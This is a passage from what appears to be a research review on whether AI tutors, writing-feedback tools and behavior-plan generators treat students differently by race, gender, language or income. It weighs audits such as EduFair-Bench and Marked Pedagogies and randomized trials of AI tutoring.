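The averages don't include the direction of each difference, so they don't show which student got the better teaching. A tutor that takes smaller steps with a student who is still learning English might be doing what a good teacher would do. There is no similar reason to teach boys and girls differently, so the language gaps are harder to interpret than the gender gaps. The results are also hard to compare with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that income was the most pervasive influence, because they measured the difficulty of the text. A tutor could use simpler vocabulary with poor students and still give them just as many hints.

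### Training a tutor to teach

A company might hope that a model trained specifically for tutoring would focus on the student's work and ignore the profile. EduFair-Bench includes one such model, TutorRL-7B. Its developers trained it from Qwen 2.5 7B using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and gets a reward for those that meet a goal, such as guiding a student without revealing the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested both models, so their results show what the training changed.

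| Size of gap (r) | Qwen 2.5 7B | TutorRL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of corrections, physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |
| Giving away answers, chemistry | 0.121 | 0.045 |
| Identifying mistakes, mathematics | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| Identifying mistakes, physics | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| First language, mathematics | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| First language, chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |
| First language, physics | 0.081 | 0.137 |

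The first four rows average over all the student traits, and the last three average over the five points of teaching.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training redistributed the bias instead of removing it. The increase in bias by first language appeared in all three subjects, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But the study trained only one small model, once, and different rewards might have had different effects. The results suggest that training for good teaching does not automatically produce equal teaching, but they do not show that it generally makes language gaps worse.

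### Names, typos and dialect

The results for less obvious cues are less consistent, but they matter more in practice because most students will never give a tutor a demographic profile.

When Zhao and colleagues gave the tutors only a name, the average gap was about 0.07 in mathematics and chemistry, which chance could largely explain, and 0.14 in physics. The effects were usually largest when the two names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Llama 3.1 8B, which had barely responded to explicit descriptions, had the largest gap, 0.205. GPT-5 mini responded less to names than to descriptions.

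A further test gave the tutor and the simulated student conflicting information about the student's gender. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gap was larger when the information conflicted. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the tutor's handling of gender is a major source of bias. However, the conflict itself might have disrupted the lessons, and the main test had already isolated the tutor's effect by telling the simulated student nothing about its background.

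Other evidence suggests that names have little effect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned in connection with grading, tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on 14.8 million prompts that covered health, salaries and the law. The researchers signaled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each cue shifted the answers. When the cue was a name, the shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.99, so the models responded to the two sets of names almost identically. The shifts from different cues for the same race had a correlation of only 0.66.

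Dialect stood out most. The models' answers to questions written in African American English followed a different pattern from their answers to the same questions with a Black name or label attached. The models may have responded to unfamiliar wording rather than to race, but a student who writes in African American English gets a different answer either way.

*Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is the only audit of a commercial tutor discussed here. It studied LiveHint AI, a chatbot that guides students through mathematics problems step by step. The chatbot is made by Carnegie Learning, the company behind MATHia. Researchers from three universities worked with the company to run the tutor on different underlying models and send it messages from simulated students. Some versions of a message added a statement such as "I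 am Spanish", while others switched from American to Indian English or included typos and slang.

The company's director of AI engineering summarizes the results in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). The tutor behaved differently depending on the underlying model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was more likely to switch to Spanish for a student who mentioned being Spanish, and it gave extra explanation in simpler language when the message contained typos or slang. The summary doesn't report how large these differences were or list the cues that made no difference, so it is useful as an example but doesn't measure how fair the product is.

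Both responses could help some students. A newcomer to the country might be relieved to read an explanation in Spanish, and a child who spells badly may need simpler text. But a fluent English speaker with Spanish parents, or a strong student who types carelessly on a phone, would find them insulting or useless. The company suggests letting students choose the language themselves, which seems better than a more accurate guess because students know which language they prefer. Gupta and colleagues similarly propose offering explanations at several levels of difficulty and letting the student pick. This would work less well than choosing a language, since students do not always know how much help they need.

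### How far the results apply to real lessons

With simulated students, researchers can repeat the same lesson and change only the student's description, which is impossible with a real student, and they don't expose any child to a biased tutor. But LLMs imitate students poorly. Education Week reported in September 2025 that, in one test, none of the LLMs produced simulated students whose mathematics and reading results matched those of real fourth, eighth and twelfth graders. Without instructions about the grade, they did far better than real students. The researcher Ekaterina Kochmar explained that developers train models to favor correct answers, so it is hard to get them to make mistakes, and even harder to get them to make the mistakes of a child who has misunderstood something. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) argues that it is difficult to know whether a system developed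 with simulated students is reliable unless the simulated students themselves are checked.

This could distort EduFair-Bench's results on tone and mistakes in particular, because the tutor may have been correcting errors that real students seldom make. Simulated students also do not lose interest when a tutor keeps explaining things they already know over several weeks, so a small difference in each lesson might do more harm in a real course than the benchmark suggests.

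After a student has answered ten questions about fractions, however, a chatbot tutor has better evidence of what the student understands than their background provides. Weissburg and colleagues expect that a tutor might then correct its first impression, perhaps slowly. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) varied how much the prompt contained about a student. With minimal information, models rated low-income students up to 0.59 points lower for graduation planning than an undescribed "student", but they rated Black female students 0.37 points higher for college counseling. When the prompt described the student in vague, negative terms without any figures, nearly every demographic group got higher ratings than the undescribed student. The effect of a label therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, and audits that supply only the label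 probably give a poor estimate of how a tutor treats students midway through a course. Education Week reports that information about a student also changes the feedback that chatbots give on essays, even though the prompt includes the student's work.

The tutoring audits also cover mostly older models. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-4o and other models from 2024, and the newest OpenAI model tested as a tutor is GPT-5 mini. There seems to be no published tutoring audit of the models of late 2026, such as those in Popov's test of filenames. The income effect is the most likely to have persisted, because it appeared in every model that Gupta and colleagues tested and in all three main models in the earlier study. Responses to disability differed in direction between models of the same generation, so the old results are little help in predicting how a new tutor will treat disabled students.

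## Do AI tools change their writing feedback and discipline advice with the student's identity?

Teachers use AI tools to comment on drafts and plan responses to misbehavior, and in both tasks a description of the student can change the advice. The evidence for writing feedback is strong when the prompt states the student's race, first language or motivation, and much weaker when the only clue is a name. The evidence for discipline advice comes mainly from one test, which the companies involved say they could not reproduce.

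### The same essay with different descriptions

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) is the most detailed audit of writing feedback. It used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders. Half were letters to a principal about whether to require community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) commented on every essay, once with each of 13 prompts. The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and write the comments that would "best address the student's needs". The other twelve added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation".

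Comments have no score to compare, so Tan and colleagues compared their vocabulary. They pooled all the comments written under one description, did the same for a contrasting description, and looked for words that were unusually common in one of the pools. Suppose "evidence" appears 300 times per 100,000 words of feedback for white students and 200 times per 100,000 for Black students. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.41. The standard error is about 0.09, so the difference is more than four standard errors from zero and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the word had appeared only three times and twice, the ratio would be the same, but the standard error would be 0.91 and the difference would mean nothing. (The actual method also uses each word's frequency in both pools together to keep rare words from producing extreme ratios.)

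For each description, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 most distinctive words that were significant for more than one model, excluding words that reflected the essay topic. They then measured what share of the feedback those words made up, not counting topic words or very common words like "the".

| Description added | Some words that became more common | Some that became less common | Share of the 20 words, no description | Share, with the description |
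|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, claim, reasoning | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | analysis, reasoning, compelling | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Low achievement | error, unclear, proofread | potential, nuanced, exploring | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Unmotivated | let's, love, interesting, why | clarity, structure, grammatical | 5.8% | 10.1% |
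| Black | powerful, experience, systemic, great | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English, vocabulary | evidence, claim, counterargument | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, education, culture, academic | evidence, claim, confusing | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful, consider | data, detail, explain, specific | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The words in the racial rows distinguish the feedback from feedback for white students, and the words in the gender row distinguish it from feedback for boys. The table compares low-achieving and unmotivated students with high-achieving and motivated ones, and the first two groups with students who had no description.

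Some of the comments are crude. GPT-3.5's feedback included a suggestion that a Black student write about how service could empower "young Black leaders" and a comment to a girl that volunteering could benefit "girls like us". Llama 3.3's feedback to a Hispanic student included a reminder to use "standard English spelling and grammar". GPT-4o's feedback to a white student called for "more specific evidence from the article".

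Labeling a writer an English learner raised the share of wording associated with English learners by 78%, and labeling a writer Black raised the share associated with Black students by 180%. The 180% increase started from only one word in a hundred, and the English-learner label changed about twice as much of the feedback. The label "white" also raised the wording associated with Black students, by 34%, so any mention of race seems to bring in some of this language. That wording was about twice as common in feedback for a Black student as in feedback for a white student. The change for girls was less than one word in a hundred, although it produced some of the most quotable comments.

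Tan and colleagues chose the words in their lists because they were common in the same feedback, so some increase was almost certain and only its size is informative. These increases therefore do not independently confirm the word lists. The same problem affects their finding that the stated description often had about ten times the effect of the student's real characteristics.

The word lists for race and gender also varied more with the assignment than the other lists did. When Tan and colleagues analyzed the two essay topics separately, the lists for achievement, language, disability and motivation overlapped by 63% to 72%, but those for race and gender overlapped by only 24% to 38%. Many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms, so the themes were more stable than these figures suggest. Still, some words suit one topic better than the other, as "responsibility" suits a letter about community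 service better than an essay about Mars.

The study is also limited because it included none of the newest models, although the models it tested commonly underlie school products such as MagicSchool (Sparks, 2026, *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*).

### Praise and withheld criticism

Tan and colleagues compare these results with two habits psychologists have found in people. One is positive feedback bias, which means giving minority students more praise and less criticism than white students for equivalent work. In 2012 Kent Harber and colleagues asked 113 white teachers to comment on a poorly written essay, supposedly by a Black, Latino or white student. The teachers were easier on the Latino student, but they were easier on the Black student only if they had little support from other teachers and administrators at their school.

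Feedback withholding bias means leaving out substantive criticism. The term comes from another 2012 paper, in which Alyssa Croft and Toni Schmader found that evaluators who worried about appearing racist gave minority students less criticism. A chatbot may reproduce such evaluators' comments even though it doesn't share their worry.

Human bias can also make evaluations harsher. Quinn (2022) tested how teachers grade identical second-grade writing presented as a Black or a white child's, and recommends standard scoring guides to reduce racial bias. A teacher can show both kinds of bias at once by writing a warm comment and still giving a low grade.

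The AI study offers some evidence that criticism was withheld from Black students. Their feedback used words such as "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often than white students' feedback did, and a teacher would need these words to explain what is wrong with an argument. But the study measured how large a share of the feedback each word made up, not the amount of criticism. If a model wrote the same 100 words of criticism for two students and added 25 words of praise for one of them, each critical word would make up a smaller share of that student's feedback, even though both students received the same criticism. Counting the separate criticisms in each set of comments would distinguish added praise from missing criticism.

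Tan and colleagues also say that the feedback assumed limited English from English learners and from Black, Hispanic and Asian students. Their word lists support this for English learners and Hispanic students, and to some extent for Asian students. The lists suggest the opposite for Black students, because "grammar", "spelling", "correct" and "formal" were all less common in their feedback than in feedback for white students. The main sign of concern about Black students' language is the word "polished". The models seem to have assumed that Black students had something important to say and that Hispanic students needed help expressing their ideas. These stereotypes could lead to different gaps in what students learn.

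### Responsive teaching or stereotyping?

Some of these changes resemble what teacher training recommends. Many educators favor culturally responsive teaching, which engages students by drawing on their identities and experiences. Tan and colleagues cite a survey in which teachers wanted AI tools to do the same. They argue that adapting to a student's identity may be better than ignoring it, provided the approach is explicit and somebody is accountable for it.

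The feedback for white students was not always better. GPT-3.5's advice to one white student was to avoid the first person and rely on facts instead of opinion. But a personal example is good evidence in a letter to a principal about community service, and a comment asking for more personal detail may improve the letter. Feedback generated without any description of the student wasn't ideal either; Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report that it was rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

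The counterargument is that the model has no information about the student except the label. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) treats this as the main difference between a teacher and a model. A teacher who knows a student well may have good reason to start with encouragement or to work on grammar, and decides this case by case. The models applied the same pattern to every student with the same label. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, a nonprofit that trains writing teachers, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn".

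Some labels justify a change in feedback more than others. "English learner" is a school's judgment about what a student needs to be taught, so some extra attention to verb tenses is reasonable. The loss of comments on evidence and reasoning is harder to defend, because a student can learn to argue and to spell at the same time. The essay itself is better evidence of a student's English than the label "Hispanic." The differences are partly due to the prompt, which, as in the tutoring audit by Weissburg and colleagues, instructed the model to adapt to a student described only by a label.

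An experiment with real students could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would randomly assign students in each group to receive comments that a model wrote either with or without a description of the student. Raters who didn't know which version a student received would judge the revised essay and, some weeks later, a new essay written without help. If Black students who received the adapted comments wrote better new essays, the adaptation would be good teaching, even if it looked stereotyped. If they enjoyed the comments more but wrote no better, or worse, the praise would be replacing instruction. The trial would need about 400 students per version in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

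### Names, music and other hints

Tan and colleagues also repeated their test with only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, instead of an explicit label. Black names somewhat increased the wording associated with the label "Black", and all names other than white male ones slightly increased the wording associated with disability and low motivation. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of explicit labels. The audits of grading and tutoring found a similar pattern.

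An earlier experiment seemed to show the reverse, with hints about race mattering more than labels. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac had ChatGPT 3.5 evaluate identical pieces of student writing. Scores rose when the prompt mentioned the student's race, but did not differ significantly between "Black" and "white". They did differ when the description only implied race, such as lower scores for a student from an "inner-city school". In *Racist or just biased?* (2024), Warr, Mishra and Oster suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to be careful when a prompt names a race, but say they cannot prove it.

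This probably wasn't racial bias. According to Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, the substantial gaps were between students labeled as low-income or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools. These labels correlate with race but also describe wealth, and chatbot tutors respond more consistently to stated income than to stated race. The experiment can't separate the effects of race and wealth. The bias was stronger when the description changed within a single chat, as it would if a teacher pasted in one student's work after another. Starting a new chat for each student avoids this increase.

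The same group next used musical taste as a proxy for race, which proved misleading. For *Gen AI is Racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) wrote a short student essay about preparing to study and changed one word, so that the student listened to either rap or classical music. Both the scores and the reading level of the feedback differed significantly. Readers objected that many websites praise classical music as an aid to concentration, so a model could favor it for reasons other than race. Warr and colleagues then replaced classical music with country music, which Americans associate with white listeners, and the effect disappeared. The largest gap in average scores among the five models was 1.7 points out of 100, in favor of rap, and the reading level of the feedback differed by no more than 0.3 grades.

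If race alone had caused the first result, that result should have persisted after the change to country music. Warr and colleagues reply that the prestige of classical music itself has racial roots. That may be historically true, but it does not show that the models inferred that the student was Black and marked the essay down for that reason.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) tested the effect of gender in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, using 600 real essays that contained words such as "he", "mother" or "girl". They either swapped these words for their counterparts or left the essay unchanged and stated the writer's gender in the prompt. A program then converted each set of comments into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between two lists showed how much the feedback changed. They also submitted 300 unchanged essays a second time to measure how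 much the comments vary by chance.

In all six models, changing male words to female ones altered the feedback more than the reverse. But those words usually refer to people in the essay, not to its writer, so this shows a response to content. The writer's stated gender made a difference only in the GPT and Llama models, the two families that Tan and colleagues tested, and not in Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The findings on stated gender may therefore not apply to other companies' products.

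The two studies also differ on what girls are told. Du and colleagues found more controlling feedback with female cues and more support for students' own choices with male ones. In the lists by Tan and colleagues, "consider" and "may" appeared more often in feedback to girls, and "try" in feedback to boys, which suggests that girls got the gentler suggestions. The evidence that stating a student's gender can change the feedback is stronger than the evidence for any particular direction of change.

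Teachers can get personalized feedback from an AI tool without giving it the student's identity. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she gives the program her scoring guide and a goal for the student's work. She might write that a student usually produces one to three sentences and should now aim for four or five. The model can then adapt its feedback to that goal. This approach helps less when a tool is connected to a school's records, because the teacher may not know which information the model receives.

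### Behavior plans

When a student repeatedly disrupts class, a teacher may write a behavior intervention plan, which sets out how adults should prevent the behavior and respond to it. Several AI products for teachers can draft these plans. In August 2025, Common Sense Media published a test of two, MagicSchool's behavior suggestions tool and a shortcut to Gemini in Google Classroom.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test by Common Sense Media that used one prompt, about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. The testers ran it 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, half of them male and half female. They concluded that the plans for students with Black names were more punitive and those for students with white names more supportive.

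For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, with reinforcement for desired behavior. Kareem's plan included setting clear expectations and teaching replacement behaviors, but did not mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression. Robbie Torney, who leads AI programs at Common Sense Media, said in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) that the plans for Black names looked pretty good one at a time. The testers saw the differences only when they compared full sets of plans, which no teacher would normally do.

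These examples only weakly support the word "punitive". An immediate response isn't necessarily harsh, and Kareem's plan is vague rather than severe. Neither the press reports nor Common Sense Media's own announcement, *AI Teacher Assistants Need Better Safety Measures* (2025), gives the number of plans that contained each kind of advice. With 50 plans per group, a recommendation found in half of one group's plans would have to appear in about 70% of the other's for the difference to be significant under the usual test. A moderate bias could therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

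Google and MagicSchool said they could not replicate the findings. In the statements quoted by Chalkbeat and Prothero, the companies do not explain how they tried, so the statements are weak evidence against the findings. A company could fail to reproduce a real pattern by using fewer prompts, different names or a newer version of the model.

Google nevertheless turned off the shortcut, which it called a precaution while it did more testing. Teachers could presumably still type the same request into Gemini. MagicSchool said it was working with Common Sense Media to detect bias better. It already displayed warnings about bias and told users not to enter students' names. Leaving names out would prevent the problem this test was designed to detect, if teachers follow the instruction.

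An appendix to *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) audits plans written in July 2024 by the IEP Assistant in Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI program. An IEP, or individualized education program, sets out the support an American school must give a student with a disability. The assistant suggested timers to keep the student on task in 48% of plans for one racial group and 4% for another, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It included short-term behavior goals in 68% of one group's plans and 24% of another's. But every plan included a system for rewarding good behavior, so the differences do not amount to harsher treatment of one group. The more serious problem was that most plans, whatever the student's race, contained something unsuitable for real use. More than half in each group, for example, called for staff training, which does not belong in a student's IEP.

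Such prompts may increase bias because they contain so little information. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, a demographic label changed ratings on a four-point scale by 0.19 points on average when the rest of the description was vague, and by 0.07 when it included concrete facts such as grades and attendance.

The change was in the opposite direction from the one Common Sense Media reported. With a vague, negative description, the label raised the rating of Black boys being considered for a gifted program by 0.56 points. This does not disprove the earlier finding, because the six models, which included GPT-5.2, are newer and were choosing a rating rather than writing a plan. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that current models are harsher toward Black students.

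Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI for behavior plans or IEPs, because these documents require information from several sources over a long period. A plan for an aggressive student, for example, should depend on what usually happens just before an outburst. The test prompt included only the student's name, a reading problem and some aggression.

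## Does uneven software lead to unequal learning?

A biased prediction harms a student's learning only if it changes what the student does and nothing later makes up for it. Many errors don't have this effect. For example, a mastery-based tutor assigns exercises on a skill until the estimated probability that the student knows it crosses a threshold. If the estimate is 0.60 when the correct figure is 0.70, and both are below the threshold, the student gets another exercise either way.

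If an error ends practice too early, the student may still meet the skill again in a later unit or learn it from the teacher. Carnegie Learning recommends that schools use its tutor, MATHia, for about 40% of mathematics lesson time, according to *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026). That leaves more than half of lesson time in which a teacher could notice that a student still can't do something, such as add fractions.

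The reverse can also happen, because a tutor that judges every group equally well can still widen the gaps between them. Suppose that only students who use the software enough gain anything from it. The average gain for a group is then

Average gain = u × g

where u is the share of the group that uses the software enough and g is the average gain among those students. If g is 0.25 standard deviations for everyone, but u is 60% for richer students and 30% for poorer ones, the richer group gains 0.15 and the poorer group 0.075. The gap grows by 0.075 standard deviations, and an audit of the tutor's predictions would find nothing wrong.

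### Who uses the software enough to benefit

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes what education researchers call the five-percent problem, a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use a learning program as much as its makers recommend. The rest don't log in at home, or sit through the scheduled screen time without doing much. Laurence Holt, who wrote about the problem in 2024, argued that online mathematics programs may most benefit the children who need them least.

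Such low use also limits how much a program can widen the gap between richer and poorer students. If 8% of richer students and 2% of poorer ones used a program enough to gain 0.25 standard deviations, the gap would grow by only 0.015 standard deviations. Unequal use becomes a serious problem when a program is both effective and popular with one group.

Usage figures depend heavily on how much use counts as enough. About 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, in 2025–26. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But only 6% met the more common recommendation of half an hour a week. The comparison does not show that Goblins caused the higher scores, because students who did more problems may have been keener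 on mathematics.

Goblins seemed to engage some English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects this was because students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher in English, Spanish and several other languages. Teachers also chose the problems, and the district encouraged them to use the tutor with struggling students.

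Whether a teacher builds the software into lessons probably matters more than how appealing the software is. In a trial in Sierra Leone where teachers ran lessons around an AI tutor, 69% of students used it for the full 12 hours requested. At the University of Maryland, where using an AI assistant was optional, only about 15% of students ever tried it. Low use there was not concentrated among less advantaged students. Hispanic students were more likely than white students to use the assistant, and students with the weakest high school grades generally used it more than those with better grades. But these results come from one university, and *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) points out that most studies of how students use AI tutors cover a few courses at a single institution.

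### Stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone

In the Sierra Leone trial, a gap widened even though nearly everyone used the tutor. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classrooms. Half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards.

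At the end of the term, the classrooms with Gemini scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488). That would move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The figures fit the formula above, since 69% of students reached 12 hours and Google estimates a gain of 0.38 for those who did.

The table shows the estimated effect for different students, calculated from Google's models.

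| Students | Effect on mathematics score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average at the start | +0.06 |
| One standard deviation above average at the start | +0.45 |
| Boys | +0.23 |
| Girls | +0.31 |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 |
| Grade 8 | +0.35 |

The differences by starting score and by grade are statistically significant, but the difference by gender is not. In ordinary classrooms, girls finished about 0.3 standard deviations behind boys who had started at the same level, so a tutor that helped girls a little more would be welcome. The trial is too small to show whether this tutor helped girls more.

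The finding about stronger students may reflect a difference between grades. Both grades took the same tests, so eighth graders probably started with higher scores. If the tutor helped eighth graders more for some other reason, such as a better match with their syllabus, it would appear to favor strong students. The model behind the first two rows doesn't separate these explanations. The negative result for seventh graders also comes from only 16 classrooms.

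If stronger students did gain more, nobody knows why. Google suspects that lower motivation, weaker reading and less experience with computers held weaker students back, although reading scores at the start made no detectable difference to the benefit. Sharing a device might also have let the stronger student in each pair do more of the thinking, but the researchers could not check this because they could not link conversations to individual students. Any of these explanations could be true even if the tutor misjudged no one. For example, a hint can be correct for every student but useful only to those who know enough to follow it.

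The benefits would probably be more unequal across a whole country than they were in the trial. The organizers provided devices and stationed a helper at every school to charge them and fix technical problems. A school without electricity or working computers would get no benefit from the same tutor.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

A trial at the University of Maryland seems to show that an AI tutor harmed students, and disadvantaged students most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in fall 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, gave their students access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that answered questions from the course materials.

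Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had access than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues estimate that access lowered grades more than twice as much for first-generation students, whose parents did not finish college, as for other students. They found little evidence that the effects differed between other groups.

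These losses are hard to attribute to the assistant because so few students used it. If the whole loss of 0.37 standard deviations fell on the 15% who did, they would have lost an average of about 2.5 standard deviations each. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the results lack credibility for this reason and adds that about 40% of the users had only one session.

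Access to the assistant could have affected even students who never opened it. An official AI tool on the course page might have encouraged students to use ChatGPT elsewhere, or led instructors to set fewer online activities. But chance is also a plausible explanation for the results. Instructors decide the grades and the number of quizzes, and with 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could make a noticeable difference. The larger loss among first-generation students could also be due to chance. If the assistant did not lower grades overall, the extra loss is not evidence that it hurt this group.

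The assistant also did little tutoring. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students toward an answer instead of giving the answer directly. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or test preparation. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, told Palmer that the study had no clear findings, and the university has held off on a wider release (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026).

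Other university trials had better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covered 47 courses and 42 instructors, found that AI tools the instructors had designed for their own courses improved learning. *Let's Chat*, by Meyer, Page and colleagues, studied an older kind of chatbot that sent students messages about their course but did not generate its own text. It raised final grades and the use of tutoring in large undergraduate courses. Its effects were generally consistent across student groups, and a tool like that improves results for all groups but leaves the gaps between them about the same.

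### Trials in which gaps narrowed

Some of the best evidence that software can narrow gaps comes from ASSISTments, even though its rule of ending practice after three right answers in a row did worse than BKT in Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations. The platform also gives students feedback while they do their mathematics homework and sends the teacher a report on how the class did.

Researchers have tested ASSISTments in two large randomized trials. Arnold Ventures' *A replication randomized controlled trial (RCT) of ASSISTments, an online study tool* reports that in the earlier trial, in Maine, the tool raised seventh graders' mathematics scores by 0.18 standard deviations at a cost of less than $100 per student. Students who started with low scores benefited most. Maine gave every seventh grader a laptop to take home, so family income affected access less than it would in many other places.

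The North Carolina trial randomly assigned 63 schools, where 53% of students were economically disadvantaged, 17% were Black and 19% Hispanic. Feng, Huang and Collins (2023), in *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning*, analyzed the state test scores of 5,991 students at the end of eighth grade. Students from the ASSISTments schools still scored higher a year after they had stopped using the platform. The benefit was larger in schools with more students from poor families and in schools with fewer white students. WestEd, which ran the trial, reports in *New research shows promising outcomes for digital learning program that supports math* that the gap between students of color and white students also narrowed.

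This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government program that rates education research, found in a 2025 review that the study met its standards without reservations. Few trials of any school program detect an effect a year after the program ends. Overdeck's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement* notes that the school closures of 2020 interrupted the year of the study, but the closures affected both sets of schools.

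In a further analysis in 2024, Feng and colleagues reported that students who had scored above the median in sixth grade seemed to gain more than those below it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This is the opposite of the result in Maine, but it doesn't contradict the finding about poor schools. ASSISTments could help most in poor schools, where students have fewer other sources of help with homework, and still help the stronger students more within each school. It would then narrow the gap between rich and poor schools but widen the gap between strong and weak students. Similarly, a larger benefit in poor schools does not prove that the poor students in them gained most.

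The evidence for ALEKS, a mathematics tutor sold by the publisher McGraw Hill, is weaker. In *Intelligent tutoring systems work as a math gap reducer*, Huang, Craig and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned sixth graders who had volunteered for extra mathematics to either ALEKS or lessons with a teacher. State test scores differed by students' race, gender and school income level in the teacher-led group, but were similar across those categories in the ALEKS group.

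McGraw Hill's *Relationship between gender ethnicity technology* summarizes a trial of the same kind with 102 students at five schools in west Tennessee, where the gap between Black and white boys was smaller with ALEKS than with a teacher. But splitting 102 students by race, gender and type of lesson leaves about 13 in each group. With groups that small, the racial gap among boys would have to differ between ALEKS and the teacher by about 1.6 standard deviations for the usual test to detect the difference reliably, without adjusting for students' earlier scores. A gap can also be statistically significant in one type of lesson and not in the other even if the two gaps are nearly the same size, so "similar" scores under ALEKS are not enough to show that it narrowed the gap.

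Still, both ALEKS trials compared the software to a teacher in a scheduled program, which removes some of the usual differences in use. That may be one reason the results were more equal than those of programs that leave students to log in on their own.

### Whom teachers help

While a class works with a tutoring program, the teacher walks around and helps individual students, so the teacher's choice of whom to help can also affect who learns. Jin and colleagues studied these choices in 14 MATHia classes with 339 students. The teachers used a live dashboard of students' progress and pressed a button to record each time they helped someone.

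Teachers tended to return to the same students. They recorded help in 2.6% of class sessions for students they had not helped before and in 6.8% for students they had. Some of that difference arises because some students stop working more often or are in classes where the teacher helps more often. After adjusting for such factors, Jin and colleagues found that earlier help raised the odds of further help by 32%, enough to raise a 2.6% chance to about 3.4%. The nine teachers they interviewed, who were not necessarily the ones in the data, said they tried to spread their attention fairly.

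Teachers recorded only 364 helped sessions, barely more than one per student. About half the students received all of this help, but even if teachers had chosen students at random, about a third would have received none.

Returning to the same students can also be good teaching, since a student who struggles in one session may still need help in the next. The adjusted comparison accounted for idle time and late starts, but not for how well each student was currently doing. Teachers were less likely to help students who had mastered new skills in the previous session, which suggests that they were responding to need. Idle students were more likely to get help during the same session, but slightly less likely to get it in the next one.

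The study did not compare students by race, gender or income. It matters here because repeated help could prolong the effects of an early mistake. If a dashboard wrongly shows that one group's students are doing fine, the teacher visits others first and may keep going back to them. No one has tested whether this happens, but audits of MATHia's mastery estimates found that BKT overestimates weaker readers' mastery.

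Jin and colleagues also report that help coincided with more learning in the same session but did not predict how many new skills a student acquired in the next session. This is weak evidence that help has no lasting benefit. They counted a skill as acquired when an additive factor model put the student's chance of a right answer above 80%. In that model, a student's chance on a skill rises only with the number of exercises done, and going from 70% to 80% takes about 59 exercises. Even an excellent explanation from a teacher would hardly affect this measure unless it led the student to do more exercises.

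### A tutor that speaks the student's dialect

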